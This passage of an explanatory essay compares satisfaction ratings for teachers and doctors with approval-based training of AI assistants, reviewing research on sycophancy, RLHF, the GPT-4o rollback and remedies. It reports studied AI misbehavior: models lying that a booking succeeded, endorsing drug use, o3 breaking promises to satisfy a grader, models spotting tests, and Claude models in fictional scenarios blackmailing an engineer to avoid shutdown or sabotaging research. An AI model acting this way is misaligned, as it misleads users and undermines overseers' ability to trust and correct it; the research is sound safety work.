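The universities' own accounts contain almost no measurements of whether teachers changed. They don't report whether grades fell, courses became harder or students learned more once ratings counted for less. These reforms therefore provide little evidence on whether relying heavily on ratings in tenure and promotion decisions had been lowering standards.

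A simple before-and-after comparison at Oregon would be hard to interpret, because the new survey began only two terms before the pandemic disrupted teaching. Oregon's departments have been rewriting their own review policies since 2023 to match the university's, and these later changes may be more useful to study. If departments finish at different times, researchers could check whether grades and workloads change first in those that switch first.

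### Ohio's law and the case for a student voice

After the Ryerson ruling, experts predicted a global "sea change" away from using student ratings for promotion and tenure, Times Higher Education reported in *‘Tide turning’ against using student evaluations to rate staff* (2018). Some universities are still moving that way. In June 2026, California Polytechnic State University's Academic Senate questioned the value of the two required items on its student evaluations, both about overall effectiveness, in its *Resolution on Student Perceptions of Learning Experience* (2026).

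Ohio has instead set a minimum weight for student ratings. Its Senate Bill 1, which took effect in June 2025, requires public universities and colleges to evaluate every full-time teacher each year. *Section 3345.452* of the Ohio Revised Code (2025) requires student evaluations to make up at least 25% of the teaching part of the review. If a professor spends 40% of her time teaching and her university weights each part of the job by time, student evaluations count for at least 10% of her whole review.

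That is a modest share, but it can have larger consequences than its size suggests. Signal Akron reports that a professor who fails to meet expectations in the same category two years in a row must undergo further review. Teaching is one of the categories, so low student ratings could help trigger a review even if the professor's research is excellent.

Under the law, an Ohio university can follow the sociologists' advice to combine ratings with other evidence, and it must include peer evaluations. But it could not adopt Ryerson's rule that ratings don't measure teaching effectiveness, and surveys made up mostly of comments, like Oregon's, would fit poorly with the law's requirement for measurable performance metrics. Faculty unions can't negotiate different rules because the bill barred bargaining over evaluations, according to the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Ohio House passes Senate Bill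 1* (2025).

*Section 3345.451* of the Ohio Revised Code (2025) also requires every survey to ask whether the teacher creates an atmosphere "free of political, racial, gender, and religious bias." The question could expose teachers who treat students unfairly because of their views. But a student may also answer "no" after hearing unwelcome facts about a political or religious subject, and teachers who expect this may avoid such subjects. Heterodox Academy argued in *Ohio’s Higher Education Reform Bill Needs Reform* that the bill's rules for measuring faculty performance were among its biggest problems for academic freedom.

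There is still a good case for giving students a say in these decisions. In a comment on Farr's article, Jim Clark pointed out that students attend a course all term, while a colleague may visit once or twice. Students can tell whether lectures are organized and work comes back on time. Clark also asked for evidence that peer reviews and dossiers are more valid than ratings. In its answers to faculty, USC described only "early empirical support" for peer review and called for more study.

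Another commenter, Keith Kinder, had chaired a department at a university that required yearly evaluations but gave no guidance on what counted as good teaching. Senior colleagues often didn't know what to look for, and some judged younger teachers by how closely those teachers resembled them. Kinder agreed that universities relied too heavily on ratings, but wanted to keep them and ask students more specific questions.

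## Studies of AI assistants and user approval

Universities that limited student ratings published almost nothing about whether their teachers behaved differently afterward. Researchers can study AI assistants more directly, by showing people a candid answer and a sycophantic answer to the same problem and comparing the ratings, or by training copies of one model in different ways and asking each the same questions.

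### How people rate sycophantic answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being one side of a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. They read an answer that either endorsed or criticized the person's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The model endorsed some participants' behavior and criticized others'.

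The table shows how far people's responses to sycophantic answers differed from responses to critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

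Candor lowered the rating, though by less than half a point when people discussed their own conflicts. People who received sycophantic answers also trusted the adviser more and were more willing to return to it. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The experiments measured intentions and practice letters, so they don't show whether any real relationship suffered.

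The experiments had no neutral answer for comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The gap in ratings could therefore come from participants liking endorsement, disliking criticism, or both. In the discussions of real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to reject the criticism.

A friendlier tone did not significantly change how participants rated the quality of the answers or how far the answers swayed them. The evidence on doctors is more encouraging, since they seem to lose less approval when they refuse tactfully. Participants gave an answer higher ratings when told that a human had written it, but they were just as easily swayed when they thought it came from an AI.

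Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the assistant's, or have the assistant make personal decisions for them. Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of each kind than of the rated conversations overall.

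When there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values by following Claude's words or moral judgments. Many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and one said "it wasn't me." Users seem to have marked Claude down only for harm they noticed. Similarly, a patient who doesn't know that an antibiotic did nothing may thank the doctor for it.

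The comparison has several weaknesses. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But the pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people rate conversations about, say, relationships more generously than those about computer code.

### Agreement in preference data

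If people generally prefer sycophantic answers, the data developers use for training should show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked three public datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. The researchers used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. In tests, the grader matched human reviewers about 92% of the time when judging whether agreement was inappropriate.

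The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
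| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. They were often right to do so, since an assistant should agree with accurate claims. For accurate factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

Moral claims that the grader judged invalid are a better test, because the assistant should disagree with them. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly favored the less agreeable answer. These figures are less certain than the overall ones, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 examples. With about 100 examples, the margin of error on the Chatbot Arena figure would be about 13 points either way.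 The Community Alignment figure may not differ from zero.

The two answers people compared in Chatbot Arena also usually came from different models. If the better model was more agreeable too, people could have chosen its answers for reasons other than agreeableness.

These results are compatible with Cheng's. Her participants read answers that differed sharply in whether they took the person's side, while many pairs in the preference data hardly differed on this. Chatbot Arena most closely resembles her third experiment, because its visitors judge answers to their own questions. Its largest reported gap was for the kind of case she tested. People may well prefer flattery about their own conduct without preferring agreement in general. A dataset of mostly coding and factual questions would then show only a small average gap, even if people preferred sycophantic answers when they asked for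 personal advice.

### How training can amplify a small preference

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on an assistant. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an assistant with a reward model built from people's choices.

In their idealized version, training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward r:

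new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. It plays much the same role as the stakes in the two-task model of experts.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Raters comparing the two kinds of answer choose agreement 55% of the time. A standard reward model fitted to those choices gives agreement a reward higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Each increase of 1 in β, the strength of optimization toward the reward, then multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, or about 1.22.

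| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if raters choose it 55% of the time | Agreement if raters choose it 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | Less than 1% |

With strong enough training, a 55–45 split among raters in favor of agreeing with a false belief produces a model that almost always agrees, while a slight lean the other way produces one that almost never does. Training does less damage to a model that rarely agrees to begin with. A model that at first agrees only 1% of the time would reach 7% at β = 10, instead of 65%.

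The example gives every agreeing answer the same reward, but in practice rewards vary, and a few very popular answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction earns 0, 90% of agreeing answers earn −0.5, and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming, earn 1. Agreement then earns less on average than correction. Light training (β = 1) reduces agreement from 20% to 17%, but stronger training (β = 3) raises it to 36% because the model produces more of the high-reward answers. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly conclude that stronger training also reduces agreement.

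Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions, adding a user's mistaken belief or challenge to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Corrections earned a higher average reward on most questions, but agreement did on roughly 30% to 40%.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had received higher rewards and decreased on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about whether sycophancy rises or falls. It doesn't show that training on preferences makes every assistant more sycophantic overall, because the overall effect depends on the mix of questions and on how the reward model treats them. The theory also assumes unlimited data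 and perfect optimization, which no developer has.

Sharma's team at Anthropic invented 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into weakening the user's judgment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, then picked the best using a preference model of the kind Anthropic trains to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was harmful. The preference model therefore did not encourage such conversations, which users appear to like, but it did little to discourage them either. However, the grader that identified harmful answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

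### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of approval affecting a widely used assistant is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

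The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was already rewarding the model for several other qualities, including correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

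User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but others were more concerned about its tone and style, and no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. A trial of whether users like a model is a poor check on training that rewards it for being liked, because flattery raises scores in both.

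OpenAI's update is some of the most direct evidence in any field that giving more weight to approval can reduce candor, because the assistant's behavior changed when the company changed its training. However, the update also included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, so the thumbs ratings could have caused most of the problem or only part of it.

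### Training models on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of user approval by making it the only thing that training rewarded. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other language models to play the users. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model toward the ones the simulated users rated best and away from the ones rated worst.

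The model learned behavior much more harmful than sycophancy. In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the model told him it was a great idea. In another, a restaurant's reservation system returned an error, but the model told the user that it had booked the table. The simulated user couldn't see the error, so the lie could earn a good rating, just as an unnecessary repair can satisfy a car owner who doesn't know what was wrong.

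A model trained on feedback from simulated users learned to give harmful answers even when only 2% of those users rewarded them. It learned to identify these users from what they wrote and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little or no increase because they did not reproduce the situations in which the model misbehaved.

Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general. They argue that the ratings are plausible for a small minority of users, which is enough for the 2% result. The study is an early demonstration of what training on approval alone can do. Commercial developers combine approval with other rewards, so the study doesn't estimate how often their assistants behave this way.

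### Training models to be warm

Raters may reward a friendly manner without wanting false answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training can make a model friendlier without making its answers less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

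The warm models' error rates averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, so accuracy fell most for people who might have especially needed sound advice.

The training process itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one test.

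Nobody rated any answers during this training, so the study isn't direct evidence about approval. But it suggests that rewarding friendliness could reduce accuracy even if raters never reward a false statement. In the terms of the two-task model, pleasing and substance competed in these AI models. They don't have to compete in people, since expressive lecturers taught more than flat ones in the Dr. Fox experiments. The result also may not apply to every way of making a model warm, since instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be.

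Ratings from AI models can create similar pressure. Bhattacharjee's team had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then used the criteria to train a small Llama model. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when trained on criteria that emphasized these values than on criteria that played them down. But the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

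### Inconsistent raters and disagreement among experts

All of these methods treat people's ratings as evidence of what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a settled preference. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may form a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Raters also interpret instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

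Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Removing inconsistent raters shifted the average, which suggests that they lean in a particular direction. If their answers had varied randomly around the same average as everyone else's, removing them would hardly have changed it. However, a person can have good reasons for answering similar questions differently, so removing these raters could discard real opinions. The 18.6% figure also concerns judgments of harm and doesn't show whether inconsistent raters like flattery more or less than other raters do.

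Expert review may catch sycophancy that users reward, but it doesn't provide a single correct rating, because experts sometimes disagree about individual answers. Three of the Meta researchers independently labeled 299 answers to check their grader, and they had to discuss the ones they had labeled differently. OpenAI's testers noticed different problems in the same GPT-4o update.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem starts with human raters. Shapira and colleagues think sycophancy comes mainly from people's preferences, which training then amplifies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from raters. The two views differ less than they seem to, because in the amplification theory even a small preference for agreement can make a model sycophantic if training is strong and the preference appears on questions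 where users are wrong. Shapira's team suspects, but has not yet tested, that the bias is strongest when the same people write the questions and judge the answers, since they may hold the mistaken belief themselves.

### What is known about current models

Cheng's team also measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When users asked for everyday advice or described harmful behavior, the models endorsed their actions far more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human figure was 0% because of how the posts were chosen. The models included GPT-4o and others from its generation, so newer ones may do better or worse.

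Sharma's classifier flagged a growing share of user-rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the share stayed below 10%. More vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became more sycophantic.

In the most recent study, published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models using 3,298 messages they wrote to elicit inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by 7 percentage points. Prendergast's theory of yes-men predicts a similar effect, because an adviser who knows what the boss thinks can shift a report toward that view.

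Knowledge of the user can't fully explain this, though, because inappropriate agreement also rose when the researchers added an earlier conversation with a different person. Adding a long, impersonal text slightly reduced it. A personal conversation may prompt a more accommodating style, whoever it is with. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally increased it.

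The 7-point increase is probably larger than the effect in ordinary use, because the messages were meant to provoke agreement. It came from information the models received when they answered, not from a change in training. The test therefore shows that current assistants can still become less candid when given a description of the user, but it does not show how much of their sycophancy comes from training on approval.

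## Where the comparison with AI assistants holds, where it fails, and which remedies transfer

Hospitals and universities have used satisfaction scores for decades. AI developers could sensibly borrow what worked there if four premises were true.

1. Users judge an assistant's answers with the same handicaps as patients and students who judge professionals.
2. Their judgments make an assistant less candid, much as scores may make a professional less candid.
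3. Users are worse off because of it.
4. A remedy that protects candor in professionals works for reasons that also apply to a trained model.

### How far users resemble patients and students

Users share most of these handicaps. They usually rate an answer before acting on it, they can rarely check expert advice themselves, and Cheng's team found that they tend to give criticism lower ratings.

Paid raters have less reason than patients to resent correction. A patient who leaves without an opioid may still be in pain, but a paid rater loses nothing when an assistant refuses an imaginary request. Findings by Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit this pattern. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who ask their own questions, preferred the more agreeable answer by 7.8 percentage points when the user's claim had minor consequences and by 16.3 when it had serious ones. Among the paid workers behind the HH-RLHF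 data, the preference was 12.5 points for minor consequences and 2.9 for serious ones. The two groups also saw different questions and answers, so personal involvement may not explain the difference. If it does, ratings are most misleading when the consequences for users are most serious.

AI developers have an advantage because their raters usually compare two answers. A rater may notice that one answer points out a mistake and the other repeats it, which is at least a reason to check. A patient sees only what one doctor did, and a user who gives a thumbs-up to a single answer also has nothing to compare it with.

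Showing that users end up worse off is harder, because Cheng's experiments measured only people's intentions. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that ratings of single conversations miss harms that build up over many, such as growing reliance on the assistant. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from assistants but their well-being did not improve, though flattery may not be the reason. The claim that users are harmed is therefore plausible but poorly tested, as is the similar claim about patients in medicine.

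### How scores change a doctor and how training changes a model

A score changes a doctor's conduct only if she knows about it, believes that something depends on it and decides to act differently. She can refuse, like the doctor in Zgierska's survey who would rather be fired than practice bad medicine. The problem is worse for AI because training involves no such decision. It adjusts the model until highly rated answers become more likely, and the only resistance comes from whatever else the model has learned.

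Direct training also makes the pressure easier to remove, because a developer can take user approval out of the reward and retrain the model. Doctors can go on fearing a bad score after the penalty has ended, or even where there never was one, so they also need reassurance.

Having more ratings makes the problem worse. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief 55% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result could easily look like an even split. With 100,000, it is about 0.16 points, and a reward model can learn the preference reliably. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, training can increase sycophancy even with unlimited ratings. But a developer with so many ratings can also measure a bias precisely, for example by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user. CMS similarly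 used an experiment to measure the effect of phone surveys.

A patient who distrusts a compliant doctor can find a stricter one, but millions of people may use the same AI model, so a mistake in its training can affect all of them at once. The developer can also correct the mistake more quickly, by replacing one model instead of persuading thousands of doctors to change. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update.

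Professionals have other reasons to resist pressure to please. A doctor who hands out opioids carelessly can lose her license or face a malpractice suit, and her colleagues may notice. People can sue an AI company, but the assistant has no license or career to lose, which again makes the problem worse. Automated review partly makes up for the lack of colleagues. Sharma's team used it to check more than 500,000 rated conversations, far more than any hospital's doctors could review by sitting in on visits.

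AI developers' greatest advantage is that they can test a change before releasing it and reverse it afterwards. They can train two copies of a model that differ in a single reward and ask both the same questions, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patients twice under different surveys. Changing a hospital survey can also be slow. The American Medical Association objected to the pain scores in 2013, but some pain questions stayed in use for another six years.

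Testing can also be fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models largely kept their general abilities. However, all ten failures already had public tests. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so being able to run tests did not help.

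### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Tests are less useful if a model behaves well only because it expects good behavior to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3 model. Part of o3's training used reinforcement learning in which an automated grader, not a user, scored its attempts at tasks. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developer intends, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The behavior is identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

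The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same version of o3 on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this experiment on two versions of o3, one from early in training and one from late.

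| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The rates themselves are less informative, because the invented documents discussed honesty so much that they probably made the models more honest overall. Neither version had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

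Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents set users against the leadership, its choices changed little. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

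These results strengthen the comparison between doctors and AI models. Training changes a model directly, but it can also produce a model that acts on its beliefs about how someone will score it, as a teacher might after studying the evaluation form. This adds a difficulty for AI, because rewarding candor in tests could teach a model only that tests reward candor. Some models in the study recognized that the choice between a grader and a user was part of a test, and chose the user for that reason. A garage inspector might likewise fail a car they would otherwise have passed if they suspect that an official sent it.

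The study covered programming, where the grader usually checks whether code works. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow simple habits for satisfying users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. They did not test whether training on users' ratings has the same effect.

Developers can sometimes catch such behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this may become less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

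### Whether trained values can act as professional norms

Some professionals accept a low score because their training and conscience keep them from giving in. AI developers try to give models something similar. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Written norms protect candor only if the model also follows them in situations its training did not cover.

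Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on a much more serious failure than flattery. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

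A very different set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. Giving such advice is close to what a candid professional does, although the test measured what the model itself did when it had an incentive to misbehave. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

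Training directly on scenarios like the test lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test but not in separate audits, so it made misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used in training, but this worked worse than simply having an AI judge reject answers in which the assistant misbehaved. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in these situations. A developer that wants to teach professional norms may therefore need a source other than ratings.

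Documents and stories can also instill values. In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training could still adopt different values, depending on which description of intended conduct they were trained on first. Medical students might similarly draw different lessons from later experience, depending on what they already believe a doctor is for.

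The benefits of Anthropic's documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training aimed to make the model less harmful, so it reinforced the same values. A doctor's norms matter most when her bonus rewards her for breaking them. A comparable experiment would train a model on good values and then reward it for pleasing users. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

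Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was more cautious seven months later. He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team showed only that some methods carry over to some unfamiliar tests. The team had also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A norm that weakens when the AI's name changes is less dependable than a good doctor's norms, even if doctors sometimes fail to follow theirs.

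### Seven remedies and their AI counterparts

The table lists remedies that hospitals and universities have tried, with the closest equivalent for AI.

| Remedy | Result among professionals | Counterpart for AI | Evidence that it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a harmful question | Medicare dropped the pain questions, with no clear effect on prescribing | Drop thumbs ratings from the reward | Partial: withdrawing the GPT-4o update undid this and other changes together |
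| Ask about specific conduct | Students' comments at Oregon became less personal, but nobody measured the effect on standards | Ask raters whether an answer corrected a mistake, separately from whether they liked it | Untested with human raters; changing an AI grader's criteria shifted inappropriate agreement by about 3 points |
| Adjust for who rates | Medicare corrects for patients' age and health, but not for refusals | Recruit representative raters and reweight their choices | Untested |
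| Require enough responses | Reduces chance error but not bias | Collect more comparisons | Theory predicts no help against a shared bias |
| Combine ratings with expert review | Universities added peer review, which was sometimes too kind; the effect on standards is unknown | Give expert testers more say in training and release | Untested, though some testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before release |
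| Lower the stakes | Universities reduced the weight of ratings but published no effect on standards | Train less strongly toward approval | Partial: weaker selection for reward meant less sycophancy where the reward favored agreement |
| Teach good refusal | Actors posing as patients preferred doctors who offered an alternative | Train on answers that explain unwelcome advice | Partial: explanations improved Claude's conduct in other situations, but a friendlier tone did not raise ratings of criticism |

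Most of these remedies have little evidence supporting them, even in hospitals and universities, so AI developers would mainly be borrowing unproven ideas. But developers can run controlled tests cheaply, so they may learn whether some of them work before hospitals do.

Removing an approval signal from training leaves commercial pressure in place. Anderson and colleagues note that charging by usage and trying to retain customers both give companies a reason to make interactions pleasant. A company could stop training on thumbs ratings and still release whichever model brings the most users back. New York's inspectors earned hourly wages and had no satisfaction scores, yet stations with more nearby rivals passed more cars.

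Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using representative raters and reweighting the data because the preference for agreement varied so much between datasets. Shapira and colleagues expect that having one group of people write the questions and another judge the answers would help. Neither team tested its suggestion. The Air Force Academy did something similar to the second when its teachers marked the calculus exam jointly.

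Hospital surveys have no adjustment for justified refusals, but Shapira and colleagues worked out what one would look like for AI. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

where β is the strength of training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and r is an answer's reward before the penalty.

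Suppose again that raters choose agreement 55% of the time, so every agreeing answer scores about 0.2 higher than a correction. The penalty is 0.2 at any strength of training. With it, a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training will still agree 20% of the time afterwards. Without it, the rate would be 65% at β = 10. In the earlier example with a few very popular agreeing answers, light training (β = 1) requires no penalty, but stronger training (β = 3) requires one of about 0.26, so a developer would have to recalculate the penalty whenever it changed the strength of training.

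Shapira and colleagues did not test their exact penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the result to select the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Such agreement can be subtle, as when an answer leaves out an inconvenient fact. Strong training against a faulty detector could also teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

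Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose how much candor they want. An assistant could act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with the user, or a coach that challenges the user. The coach would explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. They would train and judge this kind of assistant partly on delayed outcomes such as reduced regret.

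Stating an assistant's role in advance might make criticism less of a shock, since people who go to a therapist or mentor expect some of it. But the Wellesley departments that had to grade more strictly lost students. If users behave the same way, the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

### Correcting too far

A remedy for excessive agreement can make an assistant stubborn. In the experiment with actors posing as patients, requests for medication led doctors to give better care for major depression. A doctor who had learned to resist every request would have treated fewer of those patients properly.

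Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for this problem in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with real evidence for the right answer. A good assistant should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Before any special training, three of the models gave up correct answers about 50% to 74% of the time, on average, and the fourth did so 17% of the time. Each of the four used the evidence to correct 54% to 64% of its mistakes.

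The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. Ideally, the first column of figures would fall and the other two would rise.

| Type of question | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a mistake, given a reference note | Corrected a mistake, given the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
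| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Math problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

After the training, the model gave in to pressure less often on every type of question. On obscure facts it also became better at using evidence, so resisting pressure doesn't have to make a model stubborn. But on claims and math problems it ignored much of the evidence it had previously accepted. On math problems, this drop in accepting evidence was almost three times as large when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion. The training seems to have partly taught the model to discount what the user says, when it should have learned to check whether the user had given a reason.

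Training on both skills together helped, but the two did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question type. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may be why suppressing one often weakens the other. Their attempt to separate the two inside the models brought modest gains that varied by model.

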